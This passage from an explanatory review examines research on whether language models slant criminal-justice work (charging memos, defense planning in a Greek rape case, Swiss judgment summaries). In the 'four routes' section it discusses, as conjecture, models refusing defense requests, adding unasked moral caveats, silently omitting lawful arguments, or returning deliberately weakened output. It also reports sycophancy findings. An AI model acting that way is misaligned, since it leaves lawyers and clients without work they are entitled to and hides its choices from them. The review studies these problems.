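The researchers didn't vary the model's training text, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Pulvino and colleagues also considered sycophancy, which should have produced different answers for the two sides. Since the user's role changed the scores only modestly, they infer that the slant of the training text, or a choice by the developer, outweighed any sycophancy. This inference is weak because the defense prompts requested a forecast of the prosecutor's decision, which doesn't depend on who is asking.

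A simpler explanation is that the model had only one account of each incident, written by someone who had already decided to make an arrest. A careful human reader would lean toward that account too. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, citing the legal scholar Ferguson, notes that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. Court records have a related defect. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a paper on models that predict verdicts, calls the statements of fact in criminal judgments "prosecutorial narratives written to justify guilt".

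Alternatively, the model may have been poor at law. If it could not work out that a stop was illegal, it could not have weighed that flaw, even if its training text was balanced.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is the one-sided file, adding a defense witness's statement or a description of the body-camera video should lower the scores where that material helps the accused. If it is the training text, some leaning should remain even with a balanced file. If it is poor legal reasoning, the leaning should shrink as models improve.

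For *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors on whether to charge. They note that Chinese authorities publish decisions not to prosecute far less often than decisions to prosecute, which confirms one part of the supposed imbalance, at least in China.

They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for matching prosecutors' decisions, and varied the share of each kind of decision among the 2,000 training cases. Before this training, the model identified 24% of the cases that prosecutors had dropped for lack of evidence, and 64% of the cases it put in that group belonged there. After training in which such cases made up 55% of the examples, the model put far more cases in the group. It identified 91% of the cases that belonged there, but only 8% of the cases it put in the group were correct.

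An imbalance in the training data can therefore create a default leaning. Here the model leaned toward dropping cases, the opposite of what Pulvino and colleagues found. That fits their account, because the imbalance was also reversed. But Lu and colleagues adjusted a finished model with a small set of labeled cases. A developer's first round of training uses far more text, most of it unrelated to charging, so the effect there could be much weaker.

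### Do newer models lean the same way?

Pulvino and colleagues acknowledge that their model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is old and that newer models probably reason better about law. But they argue that each new model will have its own leanings, which stay hidden until someone tests for them on realistic legal work. They add that a newer model with a weaker default leaning might treat suspects differently by race, because it could pick up signals such as a suspect's name that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been too crude to respond to. This is a good argument for more testing, but it isn't evidence that current models favor prosecution.

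The Chinese study comes closest to repeating this work on recent models. Lu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model read the facts and evidence and chose between prosecution and three grounds for dropping the case: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, or guilt that did not require punishment. Unlike Pulvino and colleagues, they had a human decision for every case.

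They gave five of the models a smaller set of 100 cases, 25 that prosecutors had charged and 75 that they had dropped. The published scores don't show the direction of the errors, but approximate error rates can be calculated from them. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 recommended prosecution in about 25% of the dropped cases and recommended dropping about 9% of the charged cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were about 20% and 7%. The other three models also had a higher error rate on the dropped cases, though for DeepSeek V4 Pro the difference was slight. Because there were only 25 charged cases, the error rates for those cases are rough.

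These models leaned toward prosecution, but they agreed with most decisions to drop a case. Their fault looks milder than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The facts in the Chinese cases came from prosecutors' own published decisions, which may describe a dropped case in terms that favor dropping it, even though the researchers removed obvious giveaways. The study didn't ask any model to work for the defense, and it had no separate category for evidence that police had obtained unlawfully.

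The results do support Pulvino and colleagues' view that the prompt matters. Adding definitions of the four decisions, or one example of each, usually improved the models' overall scores, but which addition helped more varied by model. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5.4 did much worse at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. If an office found a prompt that corrected one model's leaning, it would have to test the prompt again after changing models.

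Pulvino has continued the work in Justice Innovation Lab's *AI Batch Requesting For Lawyers* (2026), which describes sending a model an entire experiment's requests at once to look for hidden bias. An earlier post by Justice Innovation Lab describes a run with four prompts and 240 texts on GPT-4o, which is newer than the model in the study but no longer current. Those 960 requests cost $2.67. At that rate, all 144,000 requests in the original design would cost about $400, so cost is no longer much of a reason to use only 20 reports. The posts cover method and cost, but not whether GPT-4o leans toward prosecution.

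### Whether lawyers would follow the memo

A slanted memo changes a case only if it influences the person who reads it. Pulvino and colleagues worry about automation bias, and some of the evidence they cite comes from courts. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose risk scores fell just above or just below the cutoffs that triggered different sentencing recommendations. These defendants should be nearly alike, yet judges gave longer sentences to those with the higher scores. The scores themselves therefore affected sentencing, even though the judges were trained and free to ignore them.

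Other studies find that people resist algorithms more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure overstates the tool's influence because it includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision anyway. The review also cites recent studies in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations.

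People who distrust an algorithm may still follow its advice. Pulvino and colleagues cite a survey in which police and legal professionals were skeptical of algorithms but still willing to use their recommendations. The form of the advice also matters. In an experiment on responses to a crisis, an instruction to call the police influenced participants much more than a notice that the call had been flagged for a risk of violence. A charging memo resembles the instruction because it ends with a recommendation.

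A memo also differs from a risk score in that it gives reasons, which could make it more or less persuasive. A prosecutor can check those reasons against the police report, but checking takes time, and the tool is used mainly to save time. Above the Law's *Prosecutorial Error* (2025) reports AI hallucinations in prosecutors' filings in criminal cases. A lawyer who files a brief without looking up its citations is unlikely to check whether a memo has left out an argument.

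Experiments with pilots are more relevant to missing arguments. In a flight simulator with an automated alert system, pilots sometimes took wrong actions because the system suggested them, and they missed events when it gave no alert. A prosecutor reading a memo that never mentions the length of the traffic stop is in a similar position to a pilot whose system gives no alert. But none of these studies gave prosecutors a drafted charging memo and measured what they did next, so we don't know how a slanted memo affects charging decisions.

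## A model drafting the defense in a sexual assault case

The defense prompts in the charging study called only for a forecast, so the model never had to argue for the accused. In *The biased co-counsel*, Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) had ChatGPT, using GPT-5, plan the defense of a client charged with rape in Greece, and varied whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman. The model wrote forceful defenses, but many of its suggestions rested on stereotypes that changed with the accuser.

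The study tests for gender bias and has no prosecution side, so it can't show which side the model favors. It is still useful here because defending someone accused of rape is lawful work that a model trained to avoid harm might resist.

### Ninety defenses of one client

In the scenario, the client and the accuser knew each other and had both been drinking at a social gathering. There was no immediate medical evidence of force, and the accuser went to the police 48 hours later. The client said the encounter was consensual or did not happen as described.

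The prompt cast the model as an experienced Greek defense lawyer known for "aggressive but legally grounded" strategies. It called for an analysis of consent, ways to challenge the evidence and an overall strategy, along with several lists:

- ten reasons why someone might make a false or exaggerated allegation on these facts
- five unknown facts that could help establish what happened
- ten further facts that would not decide the case legally but could affect how a judge saw the story

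The last question was what the client should wear to court. The prompt didn't state the client's gender, so the answer showed which gender the model assumed. The model usually assumed the client was a man and never assumed the client was a woman.

Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos ran the prompt 30 times for each accuser, each time in a new session without an account so that nothing carried over. Two researchers read all the responses, independently coded the recurring themes and kept those that appeared in at least 70% of the runs for a given accuser. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, which indicates substantial agreement. They also counted keywords to find narrower ideas, treating words such as "spouse" and "partner" as equivalent.

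### What changed with the accuser

The legal arguments were similar for all three accusers. They included the burden of proof, an honest mistake about consent and the delay in reporting. The suggested motives and supporting facts varied much more, as these counts out of 30 runs show:

| Suggestion | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motives for a false allegation* | | | |
| Pressure from a partner or family | 28 | 18 | 12 |
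| Career sabotage | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Financial leverage | 4 | 22 | 9 |
| Revenge | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Activism | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Validation of identity, or coping | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| *Facts affecting the story's coherence* | | | |
| Normal behavior afterward | 29 | 12 | 14 |
| Professional reputation | 6 | 25 | 11 |
| Voluntary cooperation with police | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| Changes in how the accuser told the story | 5 | 9 | 26 |
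| Advice from activists or other third parties | 8 | 4 | 24 |

The model also explained the same 48-hour delay differently depending on the accuser. It tended to attribute a woman's delay to regret or relationship conflict, a man's to calculation, and a transgender woman's to time spent constructing a narrative. The model sought medical or psychological history in 80% of responses about the transgender woman, but rarely for the other accusers.

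The row on cooperation may matter most to the accused. The model suggested pointing to voluntary cooperation, such as giving a DNA sample, in 22 runs with a male accuser but only two with a female accuser. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos don't make clear whose cooperation they counted, though the DNA sample suggests the client's. If so, a client accused by a woman would usually have missed a respectable argument that the same client would have received with a male accuser. The model may have left it out only because it was limited to ten facts and ranked others higher, but the lawyer still wouldn't have seen it.

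Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos attribute the differences to stereotypes in the training text, which often mentions transgender people in connection with political debates. This is plausible, but the prompt probably made the effect larger. It asked for ten motives and gave very few facts, so the accuser's gender was one of the few details the model could use. The word "transgender" may also have suggested that the accuser's identity mattered, since the other labels were just "woman" and "man". Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos suggest adding a "cis woman" condition, which would show how much of the difference comes from mentioning gender identity.

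### Whether the model passed over the law of consent

Greece reformed its rape law in 2019. Under the revised Article 336 of the Penal Code, forcing someone into a sexual act through violence or a serious threat carries at least ten years in prison, and a sexual act without the other person's consent carries up to ten years. The prosecution therefore no longer has to prove violence or resistance.

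Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos conclude that the model often bypassed this law and relied on older behavioral cues. It focused on the lack of injuries and on whether the woman had seemed distressed, gone back to work or sent friendly messages. They cite research showing that many victims freeze during an assault, so a lack of injuries or resistance is poor evidence of consent.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gender differences. The article does not report how many responses misstated or omitted the consent rule. The prompt also included an instruction to use the reporting delay and the lack of injuries to challenge the accuser's testimony. The most striking figure, normal behavior in 29 of 30 runs, came from the question about facts that were *not* legally decisive.

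Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos acknowledge that the model was working from their directions, but argue that every run had the same directions, so the prompt alone can't explain why the answers differed between accusers. This is a good defense of the gender findings, but it doesn't support the claim about consent law, which concerns what the model did for all three accusers.

The claim also confuses the definition of the crime with the evidence for it. A court that applies the 2019 law still has to decide whether the accuser consented, and Greek judges weigh evidence freely. A defense lawyer who points to a friendly message sent the next morning is making a factual argument, often a bad one, but is not necessarily applying the old law. The model made a clearer legal error when the accuser was male. It often used the client's status and clean record to argue that the client had honestly misunderstood,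 but in Greek law an honest past life is a reason for a lighter sentence after conviction, not a defense.

Some of the omissions would have hurt the client. In a Greek rape trial, the accuser can take part as a civil claimant, with a lawyer who questions witnesses and introduces evidence. The model planned only for the prosecutor, so a lawyer who relied on it would have been unprepared for a second opponent. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos also write that the model completely ignored expert evidence on alcohol, although nearly all the responses in their results listed toxicology among the missing facts that could help.

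It is hard to say whether the client got a good defense. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos say the strategies would not be viable in a real Greek courtroom, but they warn that such arguments have worked on lay jurors, who outnumber the professional judges four to three in these trials. No practicing defense lawyer wrote a strategy for comparison.

### What 90 runs can support

With 30 runs per accuser, two counts have to differ by about eight before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The counts for identity validation, 22 and two, differ by far more than that. The difference in revenge motives, 12 for the woman and 14 for the transgender woman, could easily be due to chance. The coding may have widened some of the gaps, because many responses would have revealed the accuser's gender and the article describes no attempt to hide it from the coders.

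The study therefore gives good evidence that, for this prompt, GPT-5 changed its suggestions according to the accuser's gender. It can't show how often the model would do so in other cases, because all 90 runs used one set of facts. Repeating a prompt measures how much the answers vary by chance. If the facts had included an immediate report, a visible injury or a recorded message, the model could have had enough real material to leave the stereotypes out.

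The model is also old. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that OpenAI retired GPT-5.5, a newer model, from ChatGPT in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 to developers in November.

### What developers want their models to do

GPT-5 was, if anything, too willing to attack the accuser. A developer who responded to the study by training a model to stop blaming victims could make it too reluctant to challenge the accuser at all. The model should drop the argument about friendly messages, but it might also drop a similar-sounding lawful argument that a defense lawyer has to be able to raise, such as that the accuser gave the police two incompatible accounts of how the evening ended.

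OpenAI publishes some of the rules it trains its models toward in a document called the Model Spec. When it announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should be objective by default and should avoid steering users with an agenda. This rule is right for a lawyer who wants an assessment of a case, but it gives less guidance when the lawyer asks for a one-sided defense, because an objective draft would be a failure.

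The version OpenAI (2025) published that October gives more weight to the user's wishes. In it, OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe, and ranks its own instructions to the model first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In a legal product, the vendor is the developer, so its instructions outrank the lawyer's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the developer's instructions and that the developer's goals may differ from theirs. A vendor could therefore tell the model to be cautious with sexual offenses, and a defense lawyer would see the cautious draft but not the instruction.

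OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to never using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This commitment covers OpenAI's own product, not a vendor's, and it can't prevent unintended bias.

OpenAI revised the rules again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms. For a defense lawyer's assistant, those norms favor vigorous advocacy. But care also means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, including the accuser in a rape case.

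In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the changes and quotes a warning against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model that followed this advice would not turn a request for a trial strategy into a plan for a plea just because it thought the client would be better off. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a request to help discredit an accuser who may be telling the truth.

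Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Such a document probably leaves more to the model's judgment, so it would be harder to predict from the text how Claude would handle a hostile cross-examination. Neither kind of document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect its rules.

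### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of what models do in practice. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025. Most involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations that called for more than facts and used Claude itself to label the values in each one. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to shape an answer.

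The researchers found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Claude supported its users' values in 42.7% of conversations, redirected users toward another perspective in 6.6%, and resisted in only 5.4%. Excluding the many conversations that contained no clear values to respond to, Claude supported the user in about two-thirds and resisted in about one in twelve.

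Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as rule-breaking or "moral nihilism". When users valued deception, Claude tended to respond with honesty and harm prevention. A defense lawyer may want to cast doubt on testimony that sounds sincere, for a client who may well be guilty, and a model that doesn't recognize the lawyer's professional role might mistake this for an attempt to deceive.

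Another finding, more relevant to hidden bias, is that Claude stated its values openly more often when it resisted or redirected users than when it helped them. A lawyer will therefore probably learn why Claude resists a request, but Claude is less likely to mention the values that shape a draft when it cooperates.

Huang and colleagues did not study legal work as a separate category, and their sample came from consumer accounts. They also acknowledge that using Claude to label its own conversations may have made it look more helpful than it was, though human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked.

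### Four routes from values to a buried argument

An assistant might refuse outright when a defense lawyer uploads the photographs and statements from an assault case and asks for a list of contradictions. Martin (2025), in *The AI Law Professor*, warns that criminal defense attorneys might have trouble getting AI systems to analyze evidence of violent crime, because content filters don't reliably distinguish describing harm from promoting it. Martin gives no figures, and adds that a lawyer can often solve the problem by rephrasing the request or explaining the context.

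GPT-5's behavior in the Greek case offers some evidence against this route. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos mention no refusals in 90 runs, although the case involved rape and the prompt demanded an aggressive defense. Even if there were none, the true refusal rate for that prompt could be as high as about 3%, and other prompts could be refused more often. Prosecutors work with the same photographs, so refusals would favor the prosecution only if the model refused defense requests more often.

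Moral caveats are harder to notice than a refusal. Suppose the lawyer asks for a closing argument and the model opens it by acknowledging how much courage it takes to report an assault. That opening would concede that an assault took place, though a separate note to the lawyer about the jury's sympathy could be useful. The draft might also describe a contradiction in the testimony as "understandable given the trauma", which is how the prosecution would answer the lawyer's argument.

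The evidence here is indirect. While designing their study, Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos asked AI tools to write a prompt that would expose unconscious bias in another AI tool. The tools didn't refuse, but the prompts they wrote avoided anything adversarial. The results improved when the researchers presented the task as a professor's exercise to help students notice their own biases. Instead of refusing a request, then, a model can return a weak version of what the user wanted, and the framing can change how weak it is. This may also happen with closing arguments, but that is conjecture.

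A third possibility is that the assistant leaves out a line of argument that is lawful but distasteful. Asked to prepare a cross-examination, it might cover the lighting, distances and times but omit the fact that the accuser gave two incompatible accounts. The 2025 Model Spec tells a model to be explicit when it cannot carry out an instruction, but that rule may not help if the lawyer asked for a cross-examination without mentioning the contradiction.

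In the Greek case, GPT-5 instead attacked the accuser's credibility in every way the prompt suggested. That doesn't show what it would have done without those suggestions. A better test would run the same case with only a request to prepare the defense. The cooperation row in the table suggests that a model can omit a useful argument for reasons unrelated to the argument's strength, but it doesn't show that trained values are the reason. No result here shows a model withholding an attack on credibility because of its values, so this route is also conjecture.

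The last route is a preference for cooperation. In the oxycodone case, the defense lawyer might ask for next steps and get a plan that starts with a treatment program and a plea, and raises the twelve extra minutes only if talks fail. A model trained on ratings of its answers could have learned to favor compromise, since people may rate conciliatory advice highly in everyday disputes. This route is the most speculative of the four. It is also the hardest to test, because settling is often good advice and few lawyers would be surprised to receive it. The fault would lie in the plan's order, because a lawyer negotiates a better plea after telling the prosecutor that a court may exclude the pills.

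### The same values could help the accused

All four examples disadvantage the defense, but each could be reversed. A model might refuse to help a prosecutor break down a frightened defense witness, or add a paragraph on the harms of prison to the prosecutor's sentencing memo. It might leave out a lawful but unpleasant argument about the defendant's past. A preference for cooperation could lead it to suggest that a prosecutor with a strong case offer diversion.

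Training a model to follow a general value, such as preventing harm, doesn't determine which of these happens, because either side could be harmed. In the Greek case, the accuser could suffer through a humiliating cross-examination, and the client could spend ten years in prison after a wrongful conviction. Concern for rights could favor the accused, because a criminal defendant has a right to a defense and to the benefit of the doubt.

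Findings on models' leanings also conflict. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that models gave more space to socially libertarian arguments, which might carry over into sympathy for people facing punishment. But GPT-3.5-Turbo leaned toward prosecution in the charging study, and so did GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the Chinese one, though less strongly. None of these studies separated trained values from other influences on a model.

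Sentencing is a natural place to look for mercy because judges weigh circumstances that make an offense worse against those that make it more forgivable. *Nagy nyelvi modellek igazságossági érvelésének vizsgálata* (Karsai, 2025) describes a Hungarian project that gives models anonymized human smuggling cases to measure how they weigh these circumstances. A model inclined toward mercy might give more weight to a driver's poverty or clean record, while one inclined toward protecting victims might stress the danger to the passengers. The project was unfinished when Karsai described it, and the abstract reports no results. Karsai argues that models often display coherent patterns of values, and that using them in law is justified only if people can audit and control those patterns.

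With a small change, the Greek experiment could measure which side a model favors. Researchers could give the same file to a model acting for the accuser or the prosecutor and ask for ten reasons why the defendant might be lying. If the model gave ten confident motives for the accuser to lie and ten hedged ones for the defendant, it would be favoring the defense, whatever its developer intended.

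## Court decisions summarized for prosecution and defense

Cho and colleagues had models summarize the same court decisions for a prosecutor and for a defense attorney, whereas the Greek experiment had no prosecution side. They then counted the facts and arguments each summary left out. The counts differed only slightly between the two sides, but readers with legal training found the defense summaries clearly slanted.

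### The same decision for four readers

Cho and colleagues randomly selected 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both now far behind current models, each wrote four summaries of every decision, one for each type of reader, for a total of 1,600. In criminal cases, the readers were a judge, a prosecutor, a defense attorney and a user with no stated role. In private disputes, attorneys for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defense attorney. For comparison, the researchers also scored summaries that experts had written for the law blog Swissblawg.

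The prompts for criminal cases changed the task as well as the role:

- With no role, the model simply had to summarize the judgment.
- For the judge, it had to be impartial, summarize the facts, and then set out the legal arguments as a rule, its application and a conclusion.
- For the prosecutor, it had the same two steps and a reminder of a Swiss prosecutor's duty to consider facts both for and against the accused.
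- For the defense attorney, it had to present arguments that would help a client in a similar position, give the facts supporting them, and answer the prosecution's likely replies.

### Turning omissions into a score

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that omissions are hard to verify because missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect. A check therefore has to start from the source. Cho and colleagues used two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to do this in four steps:

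1. Extract every legally relevant fact from the decision and, separately, every piece of legal reasoning.
2. Label each item as helping the defense, hurting it or neutral.
3. Check whether each summary conveys the item's meaning, in any wording.
4. Subtract the inclusion rate for harmful items from the rate for helpful ones.

The result is a favorability score between −1 and +1:

**Score = (helpful items included ÷ all helpful items) − (harmful items included ÷ all harmful items)**

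Suppose the oxycodone case reaches an appeals court, and its decision contains ten relevant facts. Two summaries select from them differently:

| Fact in the decision | Effect on the defense | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer had already written the warning | Helps | Included | – |
| The questions went on for twelve more minutes | Helps | Included | Included |
| The police report gave no reason for suspicion | Helps | Included | – |
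| The officer never said the driver could leave | Helps | – | – |
| The car had a broken tail light | Hurts | – | Included |
| The driver agreed to the search | Hurts | Included | Included |
| The officer found forty pills | Hurts | Included | Included |
| The driver admitted owning them | Hurts | – | Included |
| The driver had no prescription | Hurts | – | – |
| The trial court ruled in March | Neutral | – | Included |

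Summary A includes three of the four helpful facts and two of the five harmful ones, so it scores 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35. Summary B scores 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55. The neutral fact doesn't affect either score.

This score uses the same subtraction as the side gap, except that nobody has matched the items for strength. The twelve minutes could decide the case, but they count no more than the missing prescription. The score also ignores order, length and hedging. A summary that included all ten facts but mentioned the twelve minutes only in its last sentence would score zero, as would one that included none of the facts.

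The inclusion check also counts a fact as missing when the summary states it vaguely or distorts it, so it doesn't separate omissions from misstatements. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured the two separately in a test of eight small open models on 1,049 Canadian legal opinions. It broke each opinion's key arguments into single facts. Depending on the model, the summaries omitted 28% to 47% of these facts and misstated 3% to 6%.

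Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a different check. They change one fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much this affects the probability a language model assigns to the summary. Changing "twelve" to "two" in the police report should affect a memo's probability more if the memo discusses the twelve minutes than if it never mentions them.

### Slight differences in facts, larger ones in reasoning

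The criminal-law scores are averages over several combinations of models. The columns show which model did the grading:

| Summary for | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated role | +0.047 | +0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | +0.026 | +0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | +0.001 | +0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defense attorney | +0.012 | +0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
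| Swissblawg (human) | +0.012 | +0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |

Cho and colleagues interpret the positive fact scores for the defense as a sign that the models emphasized content that helps the defendant, but the evidence is thin. The defense summaries scored only one or two percentage points above the prosecutor summaries, while a single helpful fact in the oxycodone example moves the score by 25 points. The blog summaries, which were not written for a client, got the same fact scores as the defense summaries.

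The scores also depended heavily on which models were used. For the facts in the defense summaries, the standard deviations across combinations of models were 0.022 and 0.047, both larger than the scores themselves. The article gives no margin of error across the 100 criminal cases, so the difference between the prosecutor and defense scores could be due to chance.

The reasoning scores are better evidence that the prompts mattered. The defense summaries scored about seven points above the prosecutor summaries with either grader. But every score was negative, including the blog's, so all the summaries kept more of the reasoning that hurts the defense.

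Case outcomes may be part of the explanation. The prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, and a summary naturally gives the reasons for the outcome and drops arguments that the court rejected. If the defense won the other 43%, and summaries included the winner's reasoning 30 percentage points more often than the loser's, the average score would be 0.43 × 0.30 − 0.57 × 0.30, or about −0.04. That is close to the no-role score under GPT-4o but less than half the size of the prosecutor scores. The winner's advantage would have to be about 70 points to produce the prosecutor scores, so outcomes probably don't explain them fully.

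### What trained readers noticed

Three annotators with Swiss legal training checked ten of the cases, five of them criminal, and rated nine summaries of each. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. This difference is far larger than any difference in the inclusion scores.

Cho and colleagues reprint the case of a Serbian man whom Swiss police arrested in 2006 after his residence permit had expired. The authorities deported him, and a district office later sentenced him to 30 days in prison, announcing the order only in the official gazette. When he returned in 2011, he was imprisoned immediately. He asked to reopen the deadline for objecting, but the Federal Supreme Court refused, reasoning that he should have expected an order. The court acknowledged that officials could have told him to leave an address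 and that this would have been desirable.

A defense lawyer with a similar client would want to know about that acknowledgment. The blog quoted it and both defense summaries used it, while the other six AI summaries left it out. But neither defense summary reported that the man lost, and Llama's concluded that reopening the deadline was justified. A lawyer who relied on Llama's summary might think the man's argument had succeeded.

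The favorability score would largely miss this slant. o1's defense summary mentioned the man's earlier conviction and the warning that police would report him, but only to rebut them. The score counts both as facts harmful to the defense, just as it would if they appeared in a prosecutor's summary.

The annotators' ratings are uncertain too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.61 on how well summaries covered the facts (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.90) and 0.57 on reasoning (−0.35 to 0.89). With so few cases, the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to almost perfect agreement. On whether a summary favored the defense, Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for several raters, was 0.47 in criminal cases. The annotators could also recognize many defense summaries from phrases such as "our client", which may have influenced their answers.

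### How much of the effect is obedience

A model asked for arguments that help the client is following instructions when it writes a one-sided summary, so the difference between the defense and prosecutor summaries can't show how much the role alone changes what it selects. The instructions may also have lowered the defense's fact scores, since a model has to mention harmful facts to answer the prosecution's arguments.

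The judge and prosecutor prompts allow a fairer comparison because they set the same two steps and differed mainly in how they described the role. The prosecutor summaries scored lower in all four columns, by 0.008 to 0.025. This suggests a slight lean toward the prosecution, despite the reminder about facts that help the accused. But the differences are smaller than most of the spreads, and the four columns are not independent tests. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason to doubt such reminders. It tested eight models with assigned personas, such as political identities, and found that prompts meant to remove the resulting bias mostly failed.

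An earlier check by Cho and colleagues has a similar weakness. They had another model, o3-mini, compare o1's summaries with the blog's and rate how biased o1's omissions were on a scale of 0 to 10. Judge summaries averaged about 6.5, and defense summaries averaged about 0.5 higher. But the prompt described each summary as "tailored to support" a named role, which could have led o3-mini to rate the defense summaries as more biased.

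The source material also limits the findings. As Cho and colleagues note, a Swiss judgment records only facts that are undisputed or that a party has proved. If the officer and the driver disagreed about whether the driver consented to the search, the court would already have settled the question in its judgment. A model summarizing the police report and the driver's statement would have to choose how to present the conflict, so its summary could more easily favor one side.

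Newer models may still have trouble with omissions. *TriBench-Ko* tested whether models could recognize faulty statements in Korean judicial tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 out of 1 on items with invented content but only 0.53, about what guessing would achieve, on items that left out something important.

### When nobody states a role

Summaries requested without a prosecution or defense role matter most for detecting hidden bias, because a lawyer who types "summarize the judgment" expects a neutral account. If the model has a default leaning, it should show up in these summaries.

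The no-role summaries had the highest fact scores, above even the defense summaries. Cho and colleagues suggest that a summary with no assigned role may implicitly align with the party seeking relief or defending against charges. However, the spreads were again larger than the scores, and the reasoning scores pointed in the opposite direction. The blog is also a better baseline than zero, and the no-role summaries scored 0.035 and 0.007 higher than the blog on facts and almost the same on reasoning. The no-role summaries therefore show little sign of favoring either side more than human editors did.

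Research on political texts shows that a model's summaries can favor one side even when the model has not been assigned a role. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. Llama 3 models produced summaries that leaned right, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

The order of the material can also create a bias. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that five models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of European Parliament debates. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately before combining the results helped, though differences between political parties remained. In American criminal trials, the prosecution usually presents its case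 first and often has the last word in closing arguments, so a model with this bias could neglect the defense even if it doesn't otherwise favor either side.

### Roles that a model infers

The model could infer the role from earlier conversations even if the prompt leaves it out. Cho and colleagues warn of this "stakeholder drift bias" but didn't test for it. Other research makes it plausible.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same questions from their own accounts. When asked which companies to recommend, models with no user history named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's accounts. This shows that a test without user history can misrepresent what people see, but it does not show that the models had inferred who the users were.

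Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) come closer to the legal problem in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 college students. The students then rated political explanations that models wrote with and without this history. With the history, explanations reflected a student's views more, but only when the model could infer those views accurately. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

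Stored user profiles also made several models' personal advice more agreeable, although GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier conversations.

Models infer some traits poorly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when they stated their race, but less than 2% of the time from conversational context. A lawyer's side is probably much easier to infer, because someone who uploads police reports and asks for charging memos every day is almost certainly a prosecutor.

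If the model adapts to the user's role, a prosecutor and a public defender could both type "summarize the judgment" and get summaries that omit different facts. The prosecutor's summary might omit facts that help the accused. The no-role summaries in the Swiss study came from models with no user history, so they can't show whether this happens.

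## Models asked to decide guilt

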